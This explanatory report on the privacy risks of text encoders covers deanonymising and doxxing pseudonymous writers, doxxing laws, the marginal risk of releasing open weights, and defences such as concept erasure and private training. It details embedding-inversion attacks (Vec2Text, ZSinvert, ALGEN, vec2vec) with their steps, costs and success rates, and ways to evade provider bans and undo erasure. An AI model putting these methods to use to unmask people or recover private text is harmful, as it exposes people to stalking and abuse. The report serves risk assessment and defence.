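A wrong match harms someone who may have no connection to the original account. If a doxxer publishes 100 matches from a method with 90% precision, about ten will name the wrong person. Those people can't defend themselves by deleting the posts, because they didn't write them.

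The Hacker News site shows how easily a list of similar writers can mislead people. One user reported in *Show HN* that the site had put 19 of their 20 closest matches in bold, all with scores above 0.6, although they had no other accounts. Another user, also with no other accounts, had five matches in bold. Costco explained that the site listed 20 similar users for everyone and that a result was not by itself evidence of a second account. Someone who sees only a screenshot of the list might not know this.

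Agents can check a match more thoroughly, but they also make mistakes. 爱范儿 reports that 97% of the volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study found at least one error in their dossier. In one case, the agent mistook a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat for the page of the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation that the volunteer said could end a career.

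These errors were a small share of the total. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were impossible to settle, according to Antipov. The two sets of figures fit together because the dossiers are so long. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, the chance that a dossier with 100 claims contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

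The volunteers judged 13% of the false statements they assessed to be potentially very harmful. If that share also applied to the 3%, about one claim in 250 would be false and potentially very harmful. A reader would have trouble finding it because nearly everything around it would be true.

The best-known case of a crowd exposing the wrong person predates these tools. In April 2013, the FBI published photographs of two men suspected of bombing the Boston Marathon. Reddit users wrongly decided that one of them was Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing for a month. His family received abusive messages before police identified the real bombers the next day. Tripathi had died before the attack.

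The Reddit users were comparing photographs, so text encoders had no part in the mistake. But an encoder could give a similar crowd a false lead, since its ranking always has a first result, even if the right person isn't in the collection.

### How common doxxing is and what it does to people

Few reliable figures exist for doxxing alone. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says research on the prevalence of doxxing is limited. Surveys more often combine it with other kinds of abuse.

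The largest recent survey is Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026). Incogni and the National Organization for Women surveyed 10,000 American women and found that 27% had experienced online abuse, a category that includes doxxing, cyberbullying, sexual harassment and AI-generated harassment. The year before, the figure was nearly a quarter. Incogni calls this a 17% increase, which is about 4 percentage points.

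Incogni sells a service that removes personal data from the web, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The rise might also partly reflect differences between the two groups of women surveyed, or greater awareness of online abuse.

Some women are much more likely to be targets. The news site Enterprise Security Tech reports from the same survey that 55% of LGBTQ+ women and about 32% of non-white women had experienced online abuse. Respondents connected harassment with Facebook more often than with any other platform.

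Surveys of men and women together have produced higher figures, but they measure different things. In September 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 41% of US adults had experienced online harassment, about the same as in 2017, although the abuse had become more severe. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the definition covered offensive name-calling, deliberate embarrassment, stalking, physical threats, sustained harassment and sexual harassment. It included people who had only been called names, and it didn't list doxxing separately.

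*Who is At-Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026) is an example of work that may provide better data on which people are at risk. It surveyed 5,001 US adults about scams, harassment, account hacking and other attacks, and compared their experiences with ten circumstances that might put them at greater risk. Earlier research on these circumstances was mostly qualitative, so it couldn't show how common they were in the population.

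Research on victims is also scarce. *Fury or Fright?*, a study of people doxxed for their views on a political or social issue, describes social isolation and serious strain on their mental health. It examines how victims come to feel that society has broken an unwritten contract with them, and how the resulting fear and anger affect how they take part in civic life. Fear could plausibly lead people to withdraw, while anger leads some to speak out more.

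The security company Guardio lists self-censorship and withdrawal from public life among the effects of doxxing. Doxxers and their followers often also target the victim's relatives and close friends. Some use a published address for swatting, making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home.

None of these sources measures how often doxxers use text encoders, and victims would rarely know if one had been used against them. Enterprise Security Tech notes that many victims can't tell whether AI generated the abuse they received. They would have even more trouble telling whether software had helped someone find them.

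### Laws against publishing personal details

Doxxing laws vary from place to place and mostly apply to the person who publishes the details. In California, victims have been able to sue under the Doxing Victims Recourse Act since January 2025. According to Guardio, they can claim $1,500 to $30,000 in statutory damages, plus compensation for actual losses, punitive damages and legal fees. An older California law makes doxxing a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

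Members of both parties introduced the Stop the Doxx Act in Congress in May 2026. The bill would make publishing personal information punishable by prison.

Australia went further at the end of 2024, when its Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act made it a crime to publish someone's personal data online in a menacing or harassing way. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the offender targets people for a characteristic such as their race or religion. Victims can also complain to eSafety, which has separate schemes for children and adults.

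Intent is often hard to prove in these cases. California's criminal law, for example, requires that the publisher intended to make the victim fear for their safety. Someone who posts a name and employer and claims to be informing the public may not meet that test, even if hundreds of strangers then send threats. Victims may also have to find out who is behind an anonymous account before they can sue. A person wrongly accused of writing something may instead be able to sue for defamation.

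Courts have given some protection to information that is public but hard to put together. Paleka and colleagues point to a 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove an old newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results. They also cite US courts that have treated long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment. Neither would do much to stop a private doxxer, because the EU ruling concerns search engines and the Fourth Amendment restricts the government.

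Laws against publishing personal information don't apply to someone who links two accounts and tells nobody. Stalking or data protection laws might, depending on the country and what the person does with the information. The victim may never learn of the match, which makes these laws hard to enforce.

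## What having the model weights adds to the risk

Most of the searching and linking described so far would work with any good encoder, whether the operator downloads it or pays a company to run it. Open release adds only the risk that would disappear if people had to use a paid interface or do without an encoder.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this part the marginal risk: how much open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. Their test has six steps:

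1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences, such as laws and filters, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, calls one MIT study a cautionary tale because it assessed the risks of open models without comparing them with closed models or web search.

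How much access to the weights adds to the risk depends on the threat. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws automatically, since hackers already had tools for that. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images, because people can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop.

Encoders pose at least two threats, which come out differently:

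| Step | Searching and linking public posts | Recovering private text from embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A government, employer or stalker looks for people | A thief or a hosting company reads a database |
| Existing risk | Keyword search, chatbots, human investigators | Thefts of the text itself |
| Existing defences | Limits on scraping, stalking laws | Access controls, data protection law |
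| Evidence that open weights add to it | Weak for general-purpose encoders, stronger for authorship encoders | Moderate, since some attacks need very many queries |
| New defences | Difficult, because the posts are already public | Easier, because the database has an owner |
| Main uncertainty | Whether a paid service would notice | How much current encoders' embeddings reveal |

The added risk also depends on what was already available. Releasing one more general-purpose encoder about as good as Harrier or EmbeddingGemma 2 would add almost no risk, because an operator could already download those. But people could have made the same argument for nearly every earlier release, so it can't settle whether open release as a whole has made people less safe.

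### Downloaded encoders and paid interfaces

| | Downloaded encoder | Paid interface |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The developer sees nothing by default | The provider receives every text and can log it |
| Account bans | None | The provider can close an account |
| Cost of encoding 100 million short posts | About $33 for a small encoder | About $500 at OpenAI's 2023 price |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights can do it | Only as far as the provider allows |
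| Recall after release | Existing copies keep working | The provider can withdraw the model |

Logging is less useful for detecting misuse of encoders than of chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot to profile a dissident has to describe the task, whereas a customer paying for embeddings sends the provider a stream of posts, as a company building an ordinary search engine would, and runs the search on their own computer. A query such as "bus drivers planning to strike" might look suspicious, but it would be one of millions of lines in the log.

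An operator banned from an encoder would still have the archive but couldn't search it with a new description. A query has to go through the same encoder as the stored posts, because different encoders' embeddings are generally incompatible. The operator could encode everything again with an open model for about $33, so open release makes such bans much weaker.

The $500 estimate assumes 50 tokens per post and the price of $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens that Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) give in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The difference in cost would hardly matter to a police force, but it might matter to someone with a private grudge.

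Fine-tuning is a bigger advantage because it helps operators link accounts by writing style. The general-purpose encoder in the SADIRI-V2 tests found fewer than 1% of authors across genres, and the researchers got better results by retraining language models whose weights they could download. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that this is usually more restrictive and more expensive. Operators don't need fine-tuning to sort people by politics or health, because they can train a classifier on embeddings from a paid interface.

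Open and closed encoders differ most in whether they can be withdrawn after release. A developer who learns that stalkers favour its open encoder can take down the download page, but anyone with a copy can keep using it and pass it on. A company with a closed encoder can withdraw it for everyone at once.

### How Vec2Text turns embeddings back into text

Access to the encoder matters most for embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its embedding. An attacker can learn to do this from examples of texts and their embeddings. Anyone with the weights can produce as many examples as their time and hardware allow.

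If φ is the encoder and e is the embedding that the attacker has obtained, the aim is to find the text x̂ whose own embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Trying every text is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens. Vec2Text, the method that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes a guess and improves it:

1. Guess: a language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess from e.
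2. Embed: the encoder turns the guess into an embedding.
3. Compare: the software subtracts the guess's embedding from e, which leaves a list of numbers describing the error.
4. Correct: a second language model receives the guess, both embeddings and the error, and rewrites the guess. The process then returns to step 2.

In this invented example, the original text is "Cardiff nurse reported her manager for drinking on shift":

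| Round | Guess | Similarity to e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nurse in Cardiff was late for her shift | 0.84 |
| 2 | Cardiff nurse reported by her manager for drinking on shift | 0.97 |
| 3 | Cardiff nurse reported her manager for drinking on shift | 1.00 |

A similarity of exactly 1 confirms the guess, because two different texts almost never have the same embedding. An attacker who stopped at the second round would have nearly all the right words but would accuse the wrong person.

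Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on GTR, an open encoder from 2021, and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which was available only through an interface:

| Encoder | Length of text | Method | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 32 tokens | First guess only | 0% |
| GTR | 32 tokens | 50 rounds | 40.6% |
| GTR | 32 tokens | 50 rounds, following several guesses at once | 92.0% |
| OpenAI | About 32 tokens | 50 rounds, following several guesses at once | 60.9% |
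| OpenAI | About 81 tokens | 50 rounds, following several guesses at once | 8.0% |

Thirty-two tokens is about one long sentence. Exact recovery was rare for the longer texts, but the reconstructions still contained most of the right words.

The researchers also tested Vec2Text on the first 32 tokens of hospital notes that contained a name. It recovered 26% of these extracts exactly and 89% of the full names. The names were fake, inserted into anonymized records by earlier researchers. Some came back slightly wrong, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson", which would still help someone who had a list of patients.

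Keeping the weights private did not stop the attack on OpenAI's encoder. Morris and colleagues only had to send it texts and collect the embeddings, and they estimate that embedding 5 million passages for training would cost $35. Their slowest model took about two days to train on four workstation GPUs.

### Repeating the result

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats the main experiment using the published inversion models. Vec2Text recovered 94% of the 32-token texts from GTR embeddings, compared with 92% in the original.

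Seputis and colleagues had less success with short texts embedded by the OpenAI encoder. Morris and colleagues had not released the inversion model that they trained on 32-token texts, so Seputis and colleagues used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 4.8% of the short texts, compared with 60.9% in the original study, but closely matched the original results on texts of about 81 tokens. A real database contains texts of many lengths, so an attacker might have to train several inversion models to do well on all of them.

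Results on unfamiliar kinds of text were also generally lower than the original ones, but the attack could recover strings with little meaning. It was tested on OpenAI embeddings of passwords from an old leak and recovered 36% of those classed as easy, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Each password was embedded separately, and recovering one from the middle of a long message would probably be harder.

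### Attacks that need less access

Vec2Text has to learn each encoder separately from millions of examples. Newer attacks avoid this in several ways.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, a method for reconstructing text from its embedding that works on any encoder the attacker can query. A language model proposes ways to continue a sentence, and the software keeps the 30 versions whose embeddings are closest to the target. In tests on emails from the energy company Enron, the reconstructions revealed some information about more than 80% of the originals for every encoder tested. Each reconstruction took about 30 seconds on one GPU.

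The test behind that figure was lenient, because GPT-4 judged only whether a reconstruction leaked any information about the email. The example reconstructions are garbled but recognisable, and one correctly includes congratulations on a promotion to "MD".

Owning the weights saves the most money with ZSinvert. The software may have to compare 900 candidates for each new token, or about 86,000 embeddings for a 32-token email over three passes. At OpenAI's 2023 price, that would cost about 14 cents per email, or $140,000 for a million emails. Someone with a downloaded encoder would pay only for the GPU time, about $17,000 for the same million emails at $2 an hour. These are rough estimates. A provider would also have a good chance of noticing 86 billion requests to embed near-identical sentences.

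Other attacks use a second encoder as a stand-in for the one that produced the embeddings. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, first train a model to turn their own encoder's embeddings into text. They then take some leaked texts along with their embeddings, embed the same texts with their own encoder, and calculate a conversion between the two:

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

The rows of V are the leaked embeddings and the rows of A are the attacker's embeddings of the same texts. Multiplying any other leaked embedding by W approximates the embedding the attacker's encoder would have produced for that text.

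With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 out of 100 against two OpenAI encoders on Rouge-L, which measures overlapping wording. It scored 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, roughly its upper limit, and 7 on random numbers. With one leaked pair it scored only about 10, barely better than random, though Chen and colleagues say one pair is enough for a partly successful attack.

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, assumed that the attacker can't query the original encoder. They attached a small adapter to an open encoder and trained it on up to 8,000 leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to imitate the original. The reconstructed text was poor, with a Rouge-L of 22 on Wikipedia-based text embedded by OpenAI's encoder, compared with 14 for a direct attack using the same pairs. But in a separate test on clinical notes, the attack identified attributes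 such as age, sex and disease with 80 to 99% accuracy, which might be enough for someone looking for patients with a stigmatised illness.

Zero2Text, an attack described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), needs queries to the hidden encoder but no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A language model writes candidate sentences, and the software uses the query results to keep adjusting a conversion between the attacker's own encoder and the hidden one.

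*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, the attack that needs the least access. The attacker has only leaked embeddings, without the texts or access to the encoder that made them. Vec2vec relies on the idea that different encoders arrange the same subjects in similar patterns. It learns to translate the leaked embeddings into a known encoder's format under three main conditions: the translations must look like that encoder's real output, translating them back must return the original embeddings, and embeddings that were close together must stay close. The attacker can then apply an ordinary inversion method to the translations.

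For some pairs of encoders, this revealed information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 Enron emails, again according to a language model's judgement. However, the method needs many embeddings. Jha and colleagues measured how often the translated embedding was closer to the right text than to any of the other 8,191 in the test. The rate was 81% with 50,000 leaked embeddings for training, but only 1% with 10,000.

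The training conditions also favoured the attack, because both encoders' training embeddings came from the same Wikipedia-based collection, whereas a real thief couldn't choose what was in the stolen database. Translation was much less reliable on medical records, where the rate fell to 1% for some pairs of encoders.

| Attack | Queries to the original encoder | Leaked pairs of text and embedding |
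|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Millions, mostly for training | None |
| ZSinvert | Tens of thousands per text | None |
| Zero2Text | Some | None |
| ALGEN | None, if the attacker has pairs | About 1,000 for good results |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | None | Up to 8,000 |
| vec2vec | None | None, but tens of thousands of embeddings |

A company therefore can't fully protect its customers' embeddings by keeping its own encoder private. The last four attacks in the table use another encoder, which the attacker can download. Some of them could use a paid encoder instead, so open weights mainly make these attacks cheaper and leave fewer traces.

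*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on systems that fetch documents for chatbots, also describes a method that inverts related search results together instead of one at a time. This could matter for long documents, which these systems usually split into pieces before embedding.

### Tests on commercial embeddings in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text against two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against GTR for comparison. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

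| Kind of text | GTR (open) | Mistral (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Computer code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The closed encoders' embeddings were easier to invert than the open encoder's in every row, so an embedding isn't safe just because a company kept the weights private. The results don't show that closed encoders are generally leakier, because Elaasar and Lopes tested only one attack, trained it once per encoder and included no recent open encoder.

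The rates are much lower than the 92% from 2023 partly because the researchers allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time. They also used different texts. The 47.4% for health instructions comes from requests to a chatbot, and the study tested no patient records. Many of these requests may have followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", and the study did not measure how often the attack could have guessed them without the embedding.

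The training times give a rare direct comparison of local and paid access. Preparing the attack took about 32 hours for GTR, which ran on the researchers' own machines, and about 61 hours for each commercial encoder. The embeddings also differed in length, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. Mistral's service sometimes refused requests during busy periods, so the software had to wait and try again, which slowed the researchers down but didn't stop them.

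### Who embedding inversion puts at risk

Embedding inversion threatens people whose private text is in a vector database, a store of embeddings that software can search. They might be patients who wrote to a health chatbot, people who uploaded CVs to a recruitment site, or employees whose emails a company has indexed. It adds no risk for people whose posts are public, because anyone can already read them.

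Many of these people will not know that the database exists. Some companies send only embeddings to an outside hosting service because they believe this protects the text. Staff at the service, or anyone who broke into it, could then try to recover the text from them. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could also intercept traffic between an AI agent and the database, or that an insider could leave the database open by mistake.

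If the database also contains the original texts, a thief can read them and doesn't need to invert the embeddings. The added risk is greatest when a company has deleted the text but kept the embeddings, perhaps to comply with a rule about holding less personal data. Shorter texts are also at greater risk, because a thief could recover a one-line chat message word for word but would more likely get a topic and a few names from a page of notes.

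Recovering text from embeddings (inversion) can lead to doxxing when the text reveals who is behind an account. For example, a support group might store members' messages as embeddings under pseudonyms, and one recovered message might mention a surname. None of these studies documents a real case of someone using inversion this way.

### The case that openness adds little

Much of the best evidence on linking accounts comes from tools that were never openly released. Lermen and colleagues used encoders from Google and OpenAI, so their results did not depend on open encoders. They also used closed language models for the reasoning that increased recall several times over.

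The companies' safeguards were not much of an obstacle either. Each step looked like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking, and Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about providers' ability to detect the combination. In their test on Reddit histories, a language model refused to summarise 83 users, but because of inappropriate content in the comments, not the purpose of the request.

This is good evidence that a capable researcher can run such an attack through paid services, but weaker evidence that someone could keep doing so every day for a year under an account the provider can connect to a payment card. A provider could also notice a pattern over months that no single request would reveal. But a provider's ban can't stop a system that runs on local models, as the Mali case showed.

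Open encoders are not much worse than closed ones on current benchmarks, so serious operators would give up little quality by using them. In Microsoft's comparison on multilingual MTEB, the largest open Harrier model scored higher than the closed encoders from Google and OpenAI.

Lermen and colleagues searched the Reddit histories with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. In Microsoft's own comparison, even the smallest Harrier now beats that encoder by more than seven points on MTEB, though MTEB doesn't measure how well an encoder finds people. An open encoder would probably have worked about as well for them, but this is a guess, because nobody seems to have run their attack with one.

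Openly releasing text encoders adds little capability, because operators without them could easily switch to paid encoders and get nearly the same results. But it does take away most of a paid provider's power to stop misuse, because operators who lose access can just as easily switch to an open encoder.

Open weights probably add more to the risk of linking accounts by style than to the risk of searching by subject. Without openly released authorship encoders such as LUAR and SADIRI-V2, an operator would have to train a comparable network from scratch or find a provider whose fine-tuning service allowed it.

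### What openness does for privacy and defence

People can run an open encoder on their own computers, so they can search private text without the privacy risk of sending it to a company through a paid interface. A hospital can index its notes this way, and a lawyer can search a client's messages. Kapoor and colleagues consider this particularly important in healthcare and finance, where rules may limit how organisations store or transfer data.

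People can also use open encoders to check their own exposure. Someone with a pseudonymous account could run LUAR on its posts and on their public writing to see how similar the two look. If they used an online service instead, they would reveal both sets of writing, and the connection between them, to its operator.

Independent researchers also benefit, because they can examine which personal traits an open encoder's embeddings reveal and repeat the test years later on the same model. Such work is hard to reproduce on closed models because companies regularly retire them. Weights alone don't allow every kind of audit, though. For example, researchers also need the training data to trace where a model's bias came from, and many developers of open encoders keep that data private.

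Work on protecting embeddings also depends on access to the weights. Seputis and colleagues report that storing the numbers in an embedding at lower, 8-bit precision made Vec2Text much less effective while hardly affecting search. On one dataset, a score for how much the recovered text overlapped with the original wording fell from 59 to 19, but on another, of short questions, it fell only from 36 to 27. These tests used existing inversion models. An attacker with the encoder's weights could train a new one on the less precise embeddings, and researchers with the weights can do the same to test the defence.

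Public testing also exposes defences that don't work. One proposal was to multiply all embeddings by a secret number k. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling every embedding back to a standard length:

ke / ‖ke‖ = e / ‖e‖

The secret number cancels out, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. Other researchers have tried adding random noise to embeddings, with mixed results.

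### Disagreements over facts and over values

Supporters of open release think that providers rarely catch misuse of encoders, so little protection is lost when people run them privately. Critics think that logs and bans would deter at least the less determined misusers. This part of the dispute is factual, but no provider has published figures that would settle it. Anthropic's reports on misuse cover a chatbot, whose users, unlike an encoder's, have to say what they want.

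The two sides could also settle how much the embeddings from current open encoders reveal by repeating the 2026 tests on Harrier, EmbeddingGemma 2 and similar models. They could run Lermen and colleagues' attack with open and closed encoders and compare the results. Real cases would help most, but investigators seldom learn whether the person responsible used an encoder, or which one.

Even then, people would still disagree about who should decide which uses are acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues count it as a benefit of open models that this decision isn't left to a few companies, but a person whose stalker has downloaded an encoder might want a company to be able to cut off the stalker's access. People would also disagree about how cautious to be when nobody can reverse a release, particularly since future attacks may extract more from today's models.

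The marginal-risk test can't resolve these questions, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh an open model's benefits against its risks. Two people could agree that open encoders lead to a few extra doxxings a year and still disagree about whether private search for thousands of clinics and law firms outweighs that harm.

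## Choices a developer can make before release

Nobody can recall an encoder once other people have copied it, so a developer worried about misuse has to act before release. They can publish less of the model, or change it so that its embeddings reveal less about people.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts releases into six levels of access. The framework was written for systems that generate text and images, but it also fits encoders:

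| Level | What outsiders get | What this could mean for an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Only the developer can use it |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | Small encoders first, larger ones later |
| Hosted | A simple interface | A search box that returns texts but no embeddings |
| Cloud or API | Access for other software | Customers send texts and receive embeddings |
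| Downloadable | The weights | Anyone can run and retrain it |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Anyone can also rebuild it |

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 is the best-known staged release. In 2019, the company published four sizes of the model over nine months and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. Staging can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

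Staged release would probably achieve less for encoders than for text generators. Spam or fake news from a text generator appears in public, where researchers can find it and warn the developer. The results of a search through someone's posts stay on the searcher's computer, so the developer would learn little between stages. Releasing the small models first wouldn't withhold much capability either, since the smallest Harrier model scores within eight points of the largest on multilingual MTEB.

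A hosted search box is more restrictive than an interface that returns embeddings, because customers can't use it to search their own archives. That restricts hospitals and law firms as well as surveillance operators. An interface that returns embeddings would let them all search their archives, but it would also give them material for training an imitation of the encoder. Google trained EmbeddingGemma 2 partly on the output of its own closed encoder, and a customer could try the same with embeddings they had paid for.

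Solaiman found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2, although models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were still mostly released openly or nearly so. Most encoders are that small. Withholding authorship encoders would make the most difference, because people would have few alternatives to download.

Some developers publish their code or method but not the weights. This delays anyone who wants the model, but perhaps not for long, because training an authorship encoder like SADIRI-V2 takes little hardware. Texts labelled by author are harder to get, so withholding the training data may be a bigger obstacle than withholding the code.

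### Leaving out the author-specific parts

Some systems have a separate component for each writer, which the developer can leave out of a release. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAVoR*, trained a language model to continue a text in a particular person's style. All the writers share one set of adjustments to the model, and each writer also has a private set that stays on their own device. To train the private set, the software calculates an "author target" from the person's texts:

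q = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / ‖z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ‖

Each z is an authorship encoder's embedding of one text, so the target summarizes the person's style. Anyone with both the target and the encoder could search for that person's other accounts.

Han and colleagues released their code and overall results but withheld the author targets, the private adjustments and any generated text that someone could link to an author. Their release policy doesn't mention the authorship encoder, but they trained it on text from only 50 other bloggers, so someone with the code could probably train a similar one.

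The shared adjustments carry little of any one person's style. Han and colleagues tested them on ten writers who had taken no part in the shared training, and checked how often a separate encoder matched the generated text to the right writer:

| What the model had | Matched to the right writer |
|---|---|
| Shared adjustments only | 15.0% |
| Eight samples of the person's writing, no shared adjustments | 42.5% |
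| Shared adjustments and eight samples | 64.1% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Leaving out the private parts therefore protects a writer from people who have none of their writing, but someone with eight samples can rebuild much of what was left out. Publishing the shared part would help an imitator who had only a few samples, but it made no reliable difference with 16 or more.

Most encoders, including LUAR, have no author-specific part to remove. The closest equivalent is a ready-made index of people's embeddings, which a developer can easily leave out of the release.

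### Erasing a trait from embeddings

Concept erasure changes embeddings so that they carry less information about a chosen trait, such as religion. The simplest version assumes that the trait shows up along a single direction, u. A developer can estimate u by subtracting the average embedding of people without the trait from the average for people with it, then scaling the result to length 1. Multiplying an embedding by this matrix removes the part that lies along u:

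P = I − uuᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, that u is (0.6, 0.8), and that two posts have the embeddings x = (2, 1) and y = (−1, −3):

```
u · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
Px = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

u · y = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−3) = −3
Py = (−1, −3) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)
```

The two posts differed only along u, so they are now identical. Wang and colleagues used the same operation for the opposite purpose, removing content from a model to isolate style.

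*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes LEACE, a version that comes with a guarantee. If X stands for the embeddings and C for the trait, LEACE chooses P so that:

Cov(PX, C) = 0

This means no number in the new embeddings rises or falls with the trait on average. Among the matrices that achieve this, LEACE picks the one that changes the embeddings least. A linear classifier, such as the logistic regression an operator might use to sort people, then does no better than giving everyone the most common label. The guarantee covers only the data the developer used to calculate P.

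On new documents, some information gets through. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, used LEACE to erase a document's language or source from the embeddings of a small E5 encoder. They then trained new linear classifiers to recover what they had erased. The table gives the classifiers' AUC, a score for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the share of searches that found a matching document in the top ten:

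| Collection | Erased attribute | AUC after erasure | Match in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiLTra (Swiss) | Language | 0.577 | 96.9% |
| Fedlex (Swiss) | Language | 0.644 | 98.1% |
| SCOTUS (US Supreme Court) | Source | 0.615 | 80.0% |

Kiepura and colleagues also tried three erasure methods that had to infer the unwanted attribute from how the embeddings were arranged. All three improved the embeddings' average usefulness, because differences in language had kept documents with the same content apart.

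Erasing personal traits would probably reduce an encoder's usefulness more. A person's job or illness is often what their post is about, so removing everything that distinguishes nurses' posts would also make it harder to search for posts about nursing. Kiepura and colleagues didn't test any personal traits.

Nonlinear classifiers have still recovered a lot of information in cases where linear ones did little better than guessing. Suppose that half the people with a trait have embeddings at −1 along some line, the other half are at 1, and everyone without the trait is at 0. Both the people with the trait and those without it average 0, so LEACE removes nothing. But a classifier that measures distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly.

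Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to close this gap with a method called LEOPARD, which matches the whole distribution of the two groups' embeddings instead of just their averages. It looks for a projection that makes this quantity as small as possible:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are embeddings from one group, b and b′ are embeddings from the other, and k is a score that is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the groups are fully mixed, embeddings from each group are as close to the other group's embeddings as to their own group's, and the result is zero. The developer also chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer removes more information about the trait, but also more of the other information in the embeddings.

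Saillenfest and Lemberger tested how well LEOPARD erases traits that matter for surveillance, including gender in about 400,000 online biographies and dialect in 176,000 tweets. They report that it outperformed earlier nonlinear methods on many of the tests, with a moderate effect on the accuracy of classifiers trained for other tasks.

### How users can undo the erasure

All these methods depend on people receiving only the altered embeddings. Someone who downloads the encoder can delete the erasure if it is a separate final step, or use the output of an earlier layer if the developer has built it into the last one. With EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, a user could avoid an erasure built into the final conversion to 768 numbers by using the average that goes into that conversion.

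A developer can instead discourage the encoder from learning the trait during training. The developer trains a second network to predict the trait from the embeddings, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. According to Saillenfest and Lemberger, this doesn't fully remove the information either. Users can also fine-tune the encoder on pairs of texts by people who share the trait, which would teach it to represent the trait again.

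Concept erasure therefore suits a company that sells an interface or shares a set of embeddings better than one that publishes weights. Even that company has to predict which traits someone might search for. It also needs examples labelled with those traits, and a list of people's religions or sexualities is itself dangerous.

### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one item in its training data. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one text, and any set of possible models S:

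Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S)

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, including a text in the training data makes any training outcome at most 11% more likely. Developers usually enforce such a limit by capping each text's influence on every training step and adding random noise. Contrastive training makes the capping harder because each text also serves as a negative example for the others in its batch.

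If the guarantee covers individual texts rather than people, it weakens quickly as the number of texts by one person grows. For someone with 100 texts in the training data, the factor becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. A developer would have to cap each person's total influence, which generally means adding more noise or using less data from prolific writers.

Private training mainly protects people whose texts were in the training data. It does not protect someone whose posts an operator later runs through the finished encoder. It would be more relevant to the chatbot-style models that Desai and colleagues tested, which named writers who appeared in their training data.

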